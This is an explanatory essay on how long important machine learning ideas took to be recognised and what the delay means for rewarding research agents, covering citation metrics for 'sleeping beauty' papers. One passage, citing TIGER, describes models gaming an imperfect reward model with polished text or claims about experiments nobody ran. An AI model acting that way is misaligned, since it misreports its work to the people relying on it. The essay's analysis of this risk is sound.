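# Delayed recognition of important machine learning ideas and what it means for training AI researchers

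## What is the problem of judging research ideas by outcomes that arrive years later?

Delayed recognition is the pattern in which a scientific work receives little use or notice for years after publication and much more later. Machine learning, the part of computer science that builds programs that improve from data, has several well-known candidates: backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error; LSTMs, neural networks with a built-in memory; and attention, the central operation in today's language models. An idea's recognition lag is the time between its first clear statement and its wide adoption by researchers.

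Such lags matter in practice now that AI companies are building systems that do research. A common way to improve a system is to reward it for good outcomes, but a research idea may take a decade to prove important.

### Rewards and credit

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard vocabulary. The program, or agent, takes actions in an environment, and after an action it may receive a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, and training changes the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. This doesn't require showing the agent the right action, but someone has to decide what earns a reward and when.

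Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier choices deserve credit or blame for a later outcome. For example, suppose a draughts program makes thirty moves and wins, receiving a reward of 1, where a loss would have brought 0. Its twelfth move set the trap that decided the game, and its twentieth was a blunder that the opponent overlooked. All thirty moves receive the same reward, so the simplest training rule makes every one of them more likely next time, including the blunder. Training separates the two moves only over many games, because the blunder turns up in lost games more often than the trap does.

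The classic statement of the problem comes from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) noted that a win at chess or checkers rests on a vast number of internal decisions and asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" If a million decisions went into the win, giving each a millionth of the credit works only where the decisions are nearly independent, and machines of that sort cannot solve much. Minsky's example was Friedberg's program-writing program, which generated random 64-instruction programs and, whenever one worked, made its individual instructions more likely to appear again. It learned some extremely simple tasks but took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky attributed this to credit assignment. An instruction is useful only in combination with others, so the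 program learned little from rewarding instructions individually.

Minsky's preferred remedy, following Allen Newell, was to break the task into subgoals and reward those. Arthur Samuel's checkers program did something similar. At each move it compared its quick estimate of the position with one from looking several moves ahead, and it used the difference to correct itself. This let it learn without waiting for the game to end. The look-ahead estimate served as a proxy, a quantity measured early in place of the later outcome one cares about. Much of the difficulty with research ideas is in knowing whether any such proxy exists.

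Outside games, feedback is usually noisy as well as late, and Pignatelli and colleagues stress that this makes it hard to tell luck from good judgment. The horizon, the time between a choice and the outcome used to judge it, is a few minutes in draughts, and a computer can play millions of games. A horizon of ten years leaves few finished examples to learn from, and much else happens in the meantime.

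Developers mostly train language models with rewards that come quickly. In mathematics and programming, a checker can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that for looser qualities such as helpfulness, developers train a reward model on human preferences and use its predictions to reward another model. Research ideas have no such checker. *TIGER* (2026), a study of fitting a model's ideas to one researcher's preferences, notes that no single criterion of correctness captures what makes an idea good to that researcher.

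### Research agents and research taste

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets research with little human help. Leading companies' current systems do part of this. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had reached its goal of a "research intern" by September 2026. Such a system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The next goal, set for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) described as a system that could set its own research questions.

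A researcher differs from an intern largely in choosing what to work on. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of work, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing, to communicating the findings. Every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of what the agents wrote. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. The small fraction is only weak evidence that the agents did little planning, because a decision about what to work on takes far fewer words than the code that follows from it.

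Research taste is skill in choosing which problems, ideas and experiments are worth the effort. Definitions vary in breadth. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the judgement of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. Tong and colleagues define "scientific taste" as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact.

Researchers wait very different lengths of time to learn whether their choices were good. Within a single machine learning project, feedback is delayed and hard to interpret. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) describes how evidence arrives only after experiments have run, and how a disappointing result may then come from a misread specification, a coding error, the data processing or the infrastructure. That wait lasts only as long as the experiment, but testing whether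 an idea was worth having often takes months, the AI researcher Chris Olah writes in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), so a person gets only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. It can take much longer to learn whether a whole field will build on the idea.

Olah advises young researchers to collect proxy feedback on their ideas. They can list their ideas and have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, or watch what happens when somebody else publishes an idea they had but never tried. This feedback is worse than what they would learn by doing the work themselves, but they can get orders of magnitude more of it. Any scheme for training a research agent faces much the same tradeoff between the quality and quantity of feedback.

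### Value, evidence and recognition

Discussions of neglected ideas often fail to distinguish between value, evidence and recognition, though an idea can have one without another. An idea has *value* if pursuing it would help to explain things or solve problems. There is *evidence* for that value if somebody can already show it. The idea has *recognition* if researchers in the field have noticed it, which they show by using, citing and teaching it.

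In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts an old example from astronomy. In the third century BC, Aristarchus held that the Earth goes round the Sun. Critics answered that the stars should then appear to shift over the year, and nobody could see them do so. The critics were right that the stars should shift, but the stars are so far away that the shift is invisible to the naked eye. Friedrich Bessel made the first successful measurement of it in 1838. The idea had value some two thousand years before anyone could produce this evidence, and astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves long before Bessel's measurement.

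Évariste Galois's work on polynomial equations in the early nineteenth century led to group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, but the academicians of the day rejected his papers. Grant Sanderson, talking with Patel in *Grant Sanderson*, points out that the writing was not very coherent and the proof was incomplete. Reviewers can thus have good reason to reject a paper as written and still miss the value of its idea. Joseph-Louis Lagrange had connected solving such equations to symmetry roughly half a century before Galois, and Sanderson estimates that it took about a hundred years from Lagrange's first step for mathematicians to generally agree that the idea was good.

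The distinction matters to anyone designing a reward, because nobody can measure value directly. They can reward evidence (the experiment worked) or recognition (people cited the paper). Zhong and colleagues built a test that compares models' research proposals with the papers a human community went on to publish. A proposal that matches no paper may be a poor idea, or it may be a good one that nobody has taken up yet, so they also sent such proposals to expert reviewers. Tong and colleagues observe that an experienced researcher can often spot an advance long before the community does, which treats value as separate from recognition. But their formal definition equates a paper's potential impact with its expected citations, summed over all future years, and in practice they count only a finite number of years. Under that definition, a good idea that nobody ever cites has no impact, and if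 the cut-off comes early, an idea that takes twenty years to be recognized looks much like a bad one.

Hindsight is also less reliable than it looks. Tao holds that an idea's fruitfulness depends partly on what other people later do with it. Base ten is useful mainly because everyone uses it. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, was the first to capture language well, but another design might have done so first and become the standard. If Tao is right, recognition creates some of an idea's value, because researchers build tools and courses around whatever wins and the alternatives never get the same chance. Some of the neglected ideas may then be good ones, and a system trained on the historical record would learn to underrate them.

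### The argument in premises

The case that slow recognition stands in the way of training research agents runs as follows.

1. The value of important ideas often becomes clear only after years.
2. Early signals mislead in both directions: some good ideas look poor at first, and some poor ideas look good.
3. To learn which ideas matter, a system needs a reward signal tied to their eventual value.
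4. So training research agents in this skill will be slow, or it will rely on proxies.

Tao comes close to making the whole argument. Tao says that many great ideas were poorly received, that deep learning was a niche field for a long time, and that nobody can grade an achievement without knowing its past and future context. Tao concludes that judging such things "may never be something that you can just reinforcement learn". Patel, in the conversation with Sanderson, connects the second half of the argument to current practice. Benchmarks and training environments are essentially the same thing, so anything that can't be scored is hard to train for. But Patel also distrusts this kind of reasoning, because people keep finding deep reasons why AI cannot do something, and then it does it. Patel guesses that a way to train for conceptual breakthroughs will probably be found fairly soon, though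 it will have to differ from today's training on checkable answers.

The claim that recognition often takes years depends on how common long lags are. A handful of famous cases can show that long lags happen but very little about how common they are, because stories of neglected genius are retold more than stories of prompt adoption. Citation records for large numbers of papers provide evidence on how common the lags are. The causes of the lags also matter. An idea that had to wait for faster computers would wait less where computing power is plentiful, and one that had to wait for its opponents to change their minds might not wait at all among research agents that could test it the same week.

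Astronomy again has examples of both kinds of error. Copernicus's Sun-centred model, as Tao recalls, predicted the planets less accurately than the Earth-centred model it eventually displaced. Johann Bode's numerical rule for the planets' distances from the Sun fitted Uranus and then Ceres, which caused great excitement, but the discovery of Neptune showed that the rule was a fluke. For machine learning, the relevant evidence is how well reviews, prizes and early citations predicted which work would last, and whether celebrated results held up when others tried to repeat them.

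A signal can be wrong quite often and still be useful for training. If reviewers preferred the better of two papers only 60% of the time, and their mistakes were random, the mistakes would average out over many thousands of pairs. But if the mistakes consistently favored one side, for example by counting against unfashionable subjects, a system trained on them would learn that bias. There is some reason to worry about such bias. Christian Szegedy, a researcher whom Olah quotes, traced most of his own errors to heeding the criticisms of respected mentors, and said that most of his best work was on ideas everybody had at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw much truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are seldom asked for advice.

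The premise about the reward signal is the most open to dispute, because "tied to" can mean two things. On the strict reading, the reward has to be the late outcome itself. Even then, training doesn't always require waiting, since we already know largely how ideas from 1995 turned out. A time-split test gives a model only material from before a certain date and scores it against what happened afterwards. Experiments that replay past research in this way directly test the premise, but the models may already have been trained on accounts of the later outcomes, and what made an idea succeed in one period may not apply in the next. On the looser reading, any early measurement that correlates with eventual value is enough. Human learning supports this reading. People get only a few pieces of feedback a year but still acquire taste within a career, so they must be learning it from something other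 than outcomes that arrive decades later.

Research ideas can be judged either by waiting years for their outcomes or by using stand-ins that are available sooner, and how much this matters depends on the drawbacks of each option. The theory of learning from delayed rewards bears on how slow learning from the eventual outcomes would be. Researchers have tried citations, quick small-scale experiments and expert opinion as stand-ins, and each can fail in a different way. *TIGER* describes the general risk that training against an imperfect reward model can raise the predicted scores without improving the ideas. A model may receive high rewards for polished descriptions, repackaged literature or claims about experiments that nobody ran.

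Even if the conclusion held, automated research would not have to stall. A laboratory can have people choose the ideas and agents carry them out, which is roughly how OpenAI described its own practice in September 2026, or it can have agents try many ideas and keep whatever works. How much is lost if agents can't learn research taste depends on how much AI progress comes from choosing ideas well and how much comes from trying more of them. The relevant measurements are of what research agents already contribute and where they still need people.

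## How long did backpropagation, LSTMs, attention and other ideas take to be recognised?

A recognition lag runs from an idea's first clear statement to its wide adoption, and people disagree about both dates. The mathematics may appear first in another field, and a method may spread through one community decades before it reaches the next. It helps to also date the first convincing demonstration, because researchers had little reason to adopt the idea before then. A long wait after the demonstration looks more like neglect.

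### Backpropagation

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training it requires knowing how a slight increase in each weight would change the error. Backpropagation works this out for all the weights with one pass forwards and one pass backwards through the network. Changing each weight in turn and rerunning the network would take a million extra runs for a million weights.

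Take a network with a single weight of 3. It multiplies the weight by an input of 2 and outputs 6, when the right answer was 10, so the squared error is (6 − 10)² = 16. Going backwards, the error falls at a rate of 8 per unit of output, and the output rises by 2 per unit of weight. The error therefore falls at a rate of 8 × 2 = 16 per unit of weight, and training should raise the weight. In a larger network one intermediate value feeds several later ones, and the backward pass adds up their effects:

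effect of *u<sub>j</sub>* on the error = Σ<sub>i</sub> (effect of *u<sub>i</sub>* on the error) × (∂*u<sub>i</sub>*/∂*u<sub>j</sub>*)

The sum runs over every later value *u<sub>i</sub>* that uses *u<sub>j</sub>* directly. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) shows that finding all these effects takes only a small multiple of the computation needed to run the calculation once, however many weights there are.

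Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, says he thought of the method behind backpropagation in a Copenhagen park in 1970. He used it to estimate how rounding errors build up in long computations. His master's thesis that year did not mention neural networks, and some of its results appeared in English only in 1976. Griewank reports that the work had "little resonance" before he telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s.

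Linnainmaa may not have been first. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by LSTM co-inventor Jürgen Schmidhuber, finds the underlying calculus in work from the early 1960s but credits Linnainmaa with the first explicit, efficient version for arbitrary networks. Griewank thinks a researcher modelling chemical processes was using the method about five years before Linnainmaa, and names several people, including himself, who rediscovered it in the 1980s. These disputes move the starting date by about a decade at most. They also suggest that an idea can be unknown in one field while people in others keep finding it.

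Paul Werbos worked out backpropagation for neural networks in 1971 but, according to the online history *Backstory of backpropagation*, did not manage to publish it until about 1982. That year the psychologist David Rumelhart reinvented it and showed it to Geoffrey Hinton, who argued that it would get stuck in local minima, settings that are not the best available but that no small change improves. In 1983 Rumelhart prepared slides for a talk on backpropagation and a talk on a different method, and chose to give the second. Hinton returned to backpropagation only after trying for more than a year to get a rival method, the Boltzmann machine, to work well. In 1985, after about three years of being unsure whether backpropagation was worth writing up, Rumelhart and Hinton wrote the paper that made it famous with Ronald Williams, and it appeared in 1986.

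Neural network researchers then adopted backpropagation quickly. *Reflections on connectionist modeling* (2023), a memoir by a former graduate student, recalls a course that assigned nearly every article on artificial neural networks. This was possible before the work of Rumelhart and colleagues set off a boom in 1986.

Machine learning as a whole took far longer to recognise backpropagation. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes a 2018 interview in which Hinton recalled that support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, beat backpropagation at recognising handwritten digits, and that the machine learning community then "really lost interest". Elsewhere in AI, the "symbolic" movement long mocked and ostracised neural networks, according to Cardon, Cointet and Mazières in *Neurons spike back*. Widespread interest returned only after 2012, when a network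 trained with backpropagation won an important image recognition contest.

Neural network researchers thus adopted backpropagation about 16 years after Linnainmaa's thesis, and machine learning as a whole took about 42 years. But neural network researchers had never seen this Finnish thesis on rounding errors, so they could hardly have misjudged it. *Backstory of backpropagation* grants Linnainmaa "priority but no paternity", since almost nobody cited the thesis before the 2010s. Hinton says the 1986 paper's contribution was to show that backpropagation makes networks learn useful internal representations. If that was the important idea, psychologists accepted it almost immediately, and machine learning took about 26 years.

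### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detector to every part of an image, so what it learns about an edge in one corner works everywhere else. Later layers combine these patterns into larger ones. The design goes back to biology, and *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) begins its chronology with David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's 1962 description of simple and complex cells in the visual cortex.

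Kunihiko Fukushima published an early convolutional network, the neocognitron, in 1980, but did not train it with backpropagation. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten zip codes from the US mail. By 1998, a commercial system built on this work was reading several million bank cheques a day, but most computer vision researchers still designed image features by hand.

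The change came in 2012 with AlexNet, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton. In the ImageNet contest, systems had to sort photographs into a thousand categories, with five guesses for each. AlexNet was wrong 15.3% of the time and the runner-up 26.2%. A year later, most entrants used convolutional networks. The AlexNet paper is now the eighth most-cited paper of this century, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*.

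This is the strongest example of slow recognition of an idea already shown to work. The researchers published in prominent places and a product was in daily use, yet wider recognition still took 23 years. The sceptics had some reason for doubt, because the 1989 network read tiny images of single digits, and its success did not establish that the same design could recognise a leopard in a colour photograph.

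### LSTMs

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. During training, the error signal travels back through these steps, and each one multiplies it by some factor. If that factor is 0.9, less than 0.003% of the signal remains after a hundred steps, and the network cannot learn from anything that far back. The LSTM (long short-term memory) adds a memory cell whose content passes from step to step with a factor of 1, and learned gates control what enters and leaves it.

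Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning* (2019) gives a detailed chronology. He has an interest in early dates, having spent years arguing that others took credit for his laboratory's work, but most of these are publication dates that anyone can check. Sepp Hochreiter's diploma thesis analysed the shrinking signal in 1991. A technical report introduced the LSTM in 1995, and the main journal article followed in 1997, after reviewers rejected an earlier version. The "forget gate", which lets the cell clear its contents, dates from 1999 and 2000 and is part of the version people use today.

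*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) reported that the LSTM solved tasks with long time lags that no earlier recurrent network had solved. But the tasks were artificial, so the results showed that the mechanism worked without showing that it had a practical use. Schmidhuber's group first applied the LSTM to speech in 2004, and in 2009 LSTMs won three connected handwriting recognition competitions. In 2015, LSTMs greatly improved Google's speech recognition on Android phones. Google was using them for translation by 2016, and Facebook by 2017.

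Publication records fit this chronology. In *Long Short-Term Memory Networks Since Their Inception*, Mohapatra, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 105,238 documents from the Scopus database that mention LSTMs in the title, abstract or keywords. Few appeared between 1997 and 2002, and the numbers rose sharply after 2013. They write that the 1997 article "was not highly cited in the early days". Raw totals somewhat exaggerate this late rise in interest, because the whole literature was growing.

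A count within a single conference avoids part of that problem. In *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced the names of algorithms through the full text of papers from the main annual computational linguistics conference, from 1979 to 2020. The LSTM first appears there in 2013, sixteen years after the journal article. Within three years it was among the top ten algorithms, and from 2019 it was in decline. Speech and handwriting researchers had started using it earlier, so the sixteen-year delay applies only to language researchers.

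The LSTM paper was still heavily cited after that decline. A 2025 feature in Nature ranked the 1997 article tenth among all scientific papers by citations received in 2023. Many of the newer users work outside language. Mohapatra and colleagues found that energy forecasting was the largest area of application, with about 18,600 papers. Anyone judging the LSTM by its citations would have badly underrated it in 2002 and overrated its importance to current language models in 2023.

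### Attention

Attention lets a network weight the parts of its input differently for each output it produces. For example, to produce the word "blue" when translating *la maison bleue*, a network might give the three French words weights of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85, then take the weighted average of its internal representations of them. The network learns to compute these weights from the content of the words.

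Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention for translation in September 2014. Earlier neural translation systems had encoded each sentence as a single fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. Attention fixed this obvious problem in a task many groups were already competing on. Google's 2016 translation system combined attention with LSTMs, so the idea went from preprint to a widely used product in about two years.

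Researchers took longer to discover that a model could rely mainly on attention, without recurrence. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published the Transformer, which kept attention but dropped step-by-step recurrence, so that a computer could process all the words of a training sentence at once. They too tested it mainly on translation. In 2018 OpenAI, with its first GPT, and Google, with BERT, showed that a Transformer trained on large amounts of text could then be adapted to many language tasks. By 2020 researchers were also applying the design to images.

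Attention was therefore not a case of delayed recognition, although it is often listed as one. It spread as a component in two years and as a general architecture in four to six. To recognise its full importance in 2014, people would have had to foresee a use that its inventors had not proposed.

Schmidhuber dates attention much earlier, to a 1991 network that he now calls an "unnormalized linear Transformer". The mathematics does overlap, although the 1991 version lacked the step that makes the weights add up to one. If that network counts as the first clear statement of attention, recognition took more than two decades. But Bahdanau and colleagues arrived at attention by working on the problem of long sentences, and the 1991 date has the same weakness as Linnainmaa's 1970 one, because it marks when somebody wrote down related mathematics, before other researchers had a proposal they could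 use.

### Diffusion models and mixtures of experts

Diffusion models took about seven years to go from first publication to popular use. To build one, researchers gradually add random noise to pictures and train a network to reverse the process one small step at a time. The trained network can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the idea in 2015, with results on small and simple images. Nobody showed that the method could compete until 2020, when Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel simplified the training and produced pictures as good as those of the best rival methods. In 2022 the popular image generators, including DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, used diffusion models.

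A mixture of experts is a network made of many sub-networks, called experts, and a small gating network that decides which of them should handle each input. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton proposed it in 1991 to stop different parts of a task from interfering with one another during learning, and tested it on telling vowels apart. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues used it instead to make models larger. Their gating network picked a few experts out of thousands, so a model could have up to 137 billion weights and use only a small part of them for each word. Between 2023 and 2025 this became a common design for large language models. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion at a time.

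Mixtures of experts are a poor example of neglect, even though the lag counted from 1991 is more than thirty years. They had a steady following in the 1990s among both statisticians and machine learning researchers. They later became essential because they save computation, which matters for enormous models but hardly at all for small ones such as a vowel classifier.

### Ideas that spread at once

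Some important ideas were recognised almost immediately. A residual network adds each block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction, which makes very deep networks trainable. Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft posted the paper introducing the idea in December 2015, when they had just won that year's ImageNet contest with a network of 152 layers. By 2017, both the Transformer and the Go program AlphaGo Zero used residual connections. The paper is the most-cited of the twenty-first century, as Bela reported in the South China Morning Post. It came first in Nature's ranking for 2023, with between 19,826 and 33,339 citations, depending on the database.

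Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba posted in December 2014, is a rule for deciding how far to move each weight at each training step. It gives each weight its own step size, based on running averages of that weight's recent gradients and of their squares. Within about three years it was a standard choice, and the Transformer and BERT were both trained with it. In Mohapatra and colleagues' citation timeline for LSTM research, a 2015 paper by Kingma, presumably this one, gained attention quickly, as did Bahdanau's paper.

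Both examples count against any claim that important machine learning ideas generally take a decade or more to be recognised. They also show how much a lag depends on the chosen starting point. Schmidhuber traces residual connections through the Highway Network, which his group published earlier in 2015, back to the LSTM and Hochreiter's thesis of 1991. Adam combines momentum, which Boris Polyak described in 1964, with methods from 2011 and 2012 for scaling each weight's steps. Counting from 1991 would give residual networks a lag of 24 years, and counting from 1964 would give Adam one of 50. If Linnainmaa's thesis sets the start for backpropagation, Polyak's paper should arguably set it for Adam.

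### The lags side by side

The table below dates each idea from the earliest work that stated it in close to its current form. For backpropagation, it uses the conventional choice, Linnainmaa's thesis. It gives a range where adoption was gradual.

| Idea | First clear statement | First convincing demonstration | Wide adoption | Years from statement to adoption | Years from demonstration to adoption |
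|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, among neural network researchers | 1970 | 1986 | 1986–89 | 16–19 | 0–3 |
| Backpropagation, across machine learning | 1970 | 1986 | 2012–14 | 42–44 | 26–28 |
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 1989 | 2012–13 | 32–33 | 23–24 |
| LSTMs | 1995 | 2009 | 2013–16 | 18–21 | 4–7 |
| Attention in translation | 2014 | 2014 | 2016 | 2 | 2 |
| Transformers | 2017 | 2017 | 2018–20 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
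| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2020 | 2022 | 7 | 2 |
| Mixtures of experts | 1991 | 2017 | 2023–25 | 32–34 | 6–8 |
| Residual networks | 2015 | 2015 | 2016–17 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Adam | 2014 | 2014 | 2015–17 | 1–3 | 1–3 |

Most of the long lags are much shorter when counted from the demonstration. Counted this way, only backpropagation and convolutional networks took more than ten years to be recognised, and both delays ended in 2012 with AlexNet, a convolutional network trained by backpropagation. LSTMs also learn by backpropagation, and their rise began about a year later. The three delays were therefore largely the neglect of one research programme.

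The demonstration dates are somewhat suspect, however, because we may call a result "convincing" only because people were convinced soon afterwards. A date chosen that way will always make the second lag short. The LSTM is the clearest example. Someone who thinks the artificial tasks of 1997 should have been persuasive will count 16 to 19 years of neglect, rather than the 4 to 7 in the table.

We can't tell from the table whether recognition has sped up. Every idea in it from 2014 or later caught on within seven years, but ideas that take longer to be recognised may not be in the table yet. An idea first published in 2015 has had only eleven years so far, and if it is going to become essential by 2045, nobody may know to include it now.

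### What a list of successes leaves out

All ten ideas in the table eventually succeeded. Because the table includes no failures, it can't show how likely a neglected idea is to be good.

Citation researchers use the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper that is barely cited for a long time and then cited heavily. Like the table, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), which examines how long patents take to cite such papers, starts from work that was eventually recognised. A system that learned to pursue neglected ideas only from such cases could not learn how often neglected ideas fail. Citation counts would not help it identify which of the papers that stayed neglected deserved more attention, because the good and bad ones are both rarely cited.

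Backpropagation itself came close to going unrecognised. Several people had the method before 1982 but, as Rumelhart later put it, no one had really done anything with it. If Rumelhart and Hinton had also lost interest for good in 1983, and nobody else had taken it up, historians would have had no reason to look for precursors such as a Finnish master's thesis. We know of these precursors because a later version succeeded. If nobody reinvented an idea, historians may have no way to trace it.

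The table also omits competitors that looked at least as good at the time. Anyone judging in 1983 had to choose between several plausible methods. When Hinton asked for volunteers to program backpropagation, none of the ten students in his group agreed, because they were committed to Boltzmann machines. Backpropagation turned out to be far faster, though Hinton still called the theory behind Boltzmann machines the nicest he would ever produce.

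Some papers that are recognised late may owe their citations partly to luck. *A mathematical theory of citing* describes a simulation in which scientists pick their references at random and no paper is better than any other. The simulation still produces a paper that goes unnoticed for ten years and then collects more and more citations. Luck of this sort can explain some of the odd citation curves in any large collection, though not why LSTMs won handwriting contests. A late rise in citations is therefore not enough to show that a paper had hidden merit.

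Citation rankings also change a lot among less famous papers. *Citation Amnesia* (2024), a study of how far back researchers in language processing and other fields cite, names the LSTM as an idea whose prominence came late. It also found that the citation rankings of papers from the 1990s had little or no correlation with their rankings in later periods. For papers from 2000 to 2010, the correlation between rankings in the early and late 2010s was 0.46. Many papers therefore rose or fell a long way, and the famous cases are only some of those that rose.

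To find out how common long lags are, one has to track all the papers published in a given year from publication onward, including those that nobody remembers.

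## How common is delayed recognition when citations are counted?

Citation researchers have done this kind of tracking for whole years of scientific publishing. Their estimates of how common delayed recognition is range from about 1 paper in 28,000 to nearly every paper examined. Much of that spread comes from differences in how they decide that a paper was neglected.

### Thresholds for sleep and awakening

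Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which, wrote about "delayed recognition" in 1980 and later defined it by citation counts. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) gives the 1990 definition, under which a paper qualifies if it has at most 10 citations ten years after publication and ten times as many after twenty years.

The name "sleeping beauty" comes from van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, who set thresholds for three things:

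- **Length of sleep:** between five and ten years after publication.
- **Depth of sleep:** at most one citation a year on average for a deep sleep, and between one and two for a lighter one.
- **Intensity of awakening:** the number of citations in the four years after the sleep, with the lowest class starting at 21.

A paper published in 1988 that was cited 8 times by the end of 1997 and 25 more times over the next four years therefore counts as a sleeping beauty, but it would not if it had been cited only 19 times in those four years.

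Van Raan found that the number of qualifying papers, *N*, depends on the length of sleep *s*, the citations during sleep *c<sub>s</sub>* and the citations after awakening *c<sub>w</sub>* roughly as follows:

*N* ∝ *s*<sup>−2.7</sup> × *c<sub>s</sub>*<sup>2.5</sup> × *c<sub>w</sub>*<sup>−6.6</sup>

Doubling the required length of sleep cuts the number of papers that qualify by a factor of about 6, and doubling the citations required afterwards cuts it by a factor of about 100. Small changes to these thresholds can therefore make sleeping beauties look common or almost non-existent.

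Whether an article counts as a case of delayed recognition can depend on whether self-citations are included. Mir and Ausloos found that Garfield's own 1980 article on delayed recognition fails Garfield's test because it had 21 citations by 1990, 16 of them from Garfield himself. Van Raan excludes self-citations, which leaves the article with 10 citations in 25 years and then 20 between 2007 and 2010. Mir and Ausloos classify it as a sleeping beauty on van Raan's criteria, although 20 citations is one short of the minimum for the lowest class in van Raan's 2004 table.

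### The beauty coefficient

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, wanted a measure without thresholds. Their beauty coefficient, *B*, compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line drawn from its citations in the year of publication to those in its best year. Let *c<sub>t</sub>* be the citations received *t* years after publication, and let the best year be *t<sub>m</sub>*. The height of the line in year *t* is

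*ℓ<sub>t</sub>* = *c*<sub>0</sub> + (*c<sub>t<sub>m</sub></sub>* − *c*<sub>0</sub>) × *t*/*t<sub>m</sub>*

and the coefficient adds up the gaps between the line and the actual citations:

*B* = Σ (*ℓ<sub>t</sub>* − *c<sub>t</sub>*) / max(1, *c<sub>t</sub>*), summed from *t* = 0 to *t<sub>m</sub>*

Dividing by *c<sub>t</sub>* makes a gap count for less in a year when the paper was already getting citations. In a year with no citations, the divisor is 1 to avoid dividing by zero.

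Two hypothetical papers both peak at 10 citations in year 4. From year 0 to year 4, one receives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 citations, and the other receives 0, 5, 8, 9 and 10.

| Year | Line | Late paper: citations | Late paper: contribution to *B* | Early paper: citations | Early paper: contribution to *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 8 | −0.38 |
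| 3 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 9 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | **15** | 32 | **about −1** |

The late paper has by far the higher coefficient, with less than a third as many citations. *B* measures when recognition came and how high it peaked, not how important the paper is.

Ke and colleagues date the awakening to the year when the citation curve is farthest from the line. For the late paper, this is year 3, the last year before its burst of citations.

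### Rare exceptions or a matter of degree?

Wolfgang Glänzel and Garfield thought delayed recognition so unusual that they called their article on it *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (Glänzel and Garfield, 2004). Of about 450,000 papers in the 1980 index, they found 60 (1.3 in 10,000) that had few citations at first and many later. They concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

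*Better Late Than Never?*, the underlying study by Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, found the 60 papers using an initial period of neglect of three years, not the five the article describes. A paper could have at most one citation in that period. When the study allowed at most two citations in five years, the number fell to 16, which is the 1 in 28,000 above. In both cases, a paper also needed at least 50 later citations and ten times its journal's average. Requiring 100 later citations instead gave 77 papers for the three-year period and 29 for the five-year one.

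In this study, about a quarter of all the 1980 papers had more than 15 citations by 2000. Among those with no citations in their first five years, only 0.3% did.

Van Raan's count for 1988 was similarly low. Of roughly a million papers, 48 were rarely cited for ten years and then drew many citations, and another 311 were cited slightly more often before their citations rose. Van Raan estimated that looser thresholds would give 100 to 1,000 such papers a year, or 0.01% to 0.1%. People often quote only the 0.01%. Aghayeva's *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*, for example, gives van Raan's rate as about 0.01% and adds that the work of Ke and colleagues raises it at least a hundredfold.

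Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for 22 million papers but did not estimate how common sleeping beauties are. They found a continuous spread from ordinary papers to extreme ones, with no gap where sleeping beauties begin. A hundredfold increase on 0.01% would be 1%, and the top 1% of their papers have a *B* of about 33 or more. A paper with no citations until year 8 and then 10 in that year has a *B* of 35, and whether it was neglected or just slow to gain citations is a matter of judgment.

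The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Van Raan also described the distribution as continuous, and Ke and colleagues agree that the vast majority of papers have low coefficients. They disagree over whether to call the extreme cases exceptions.

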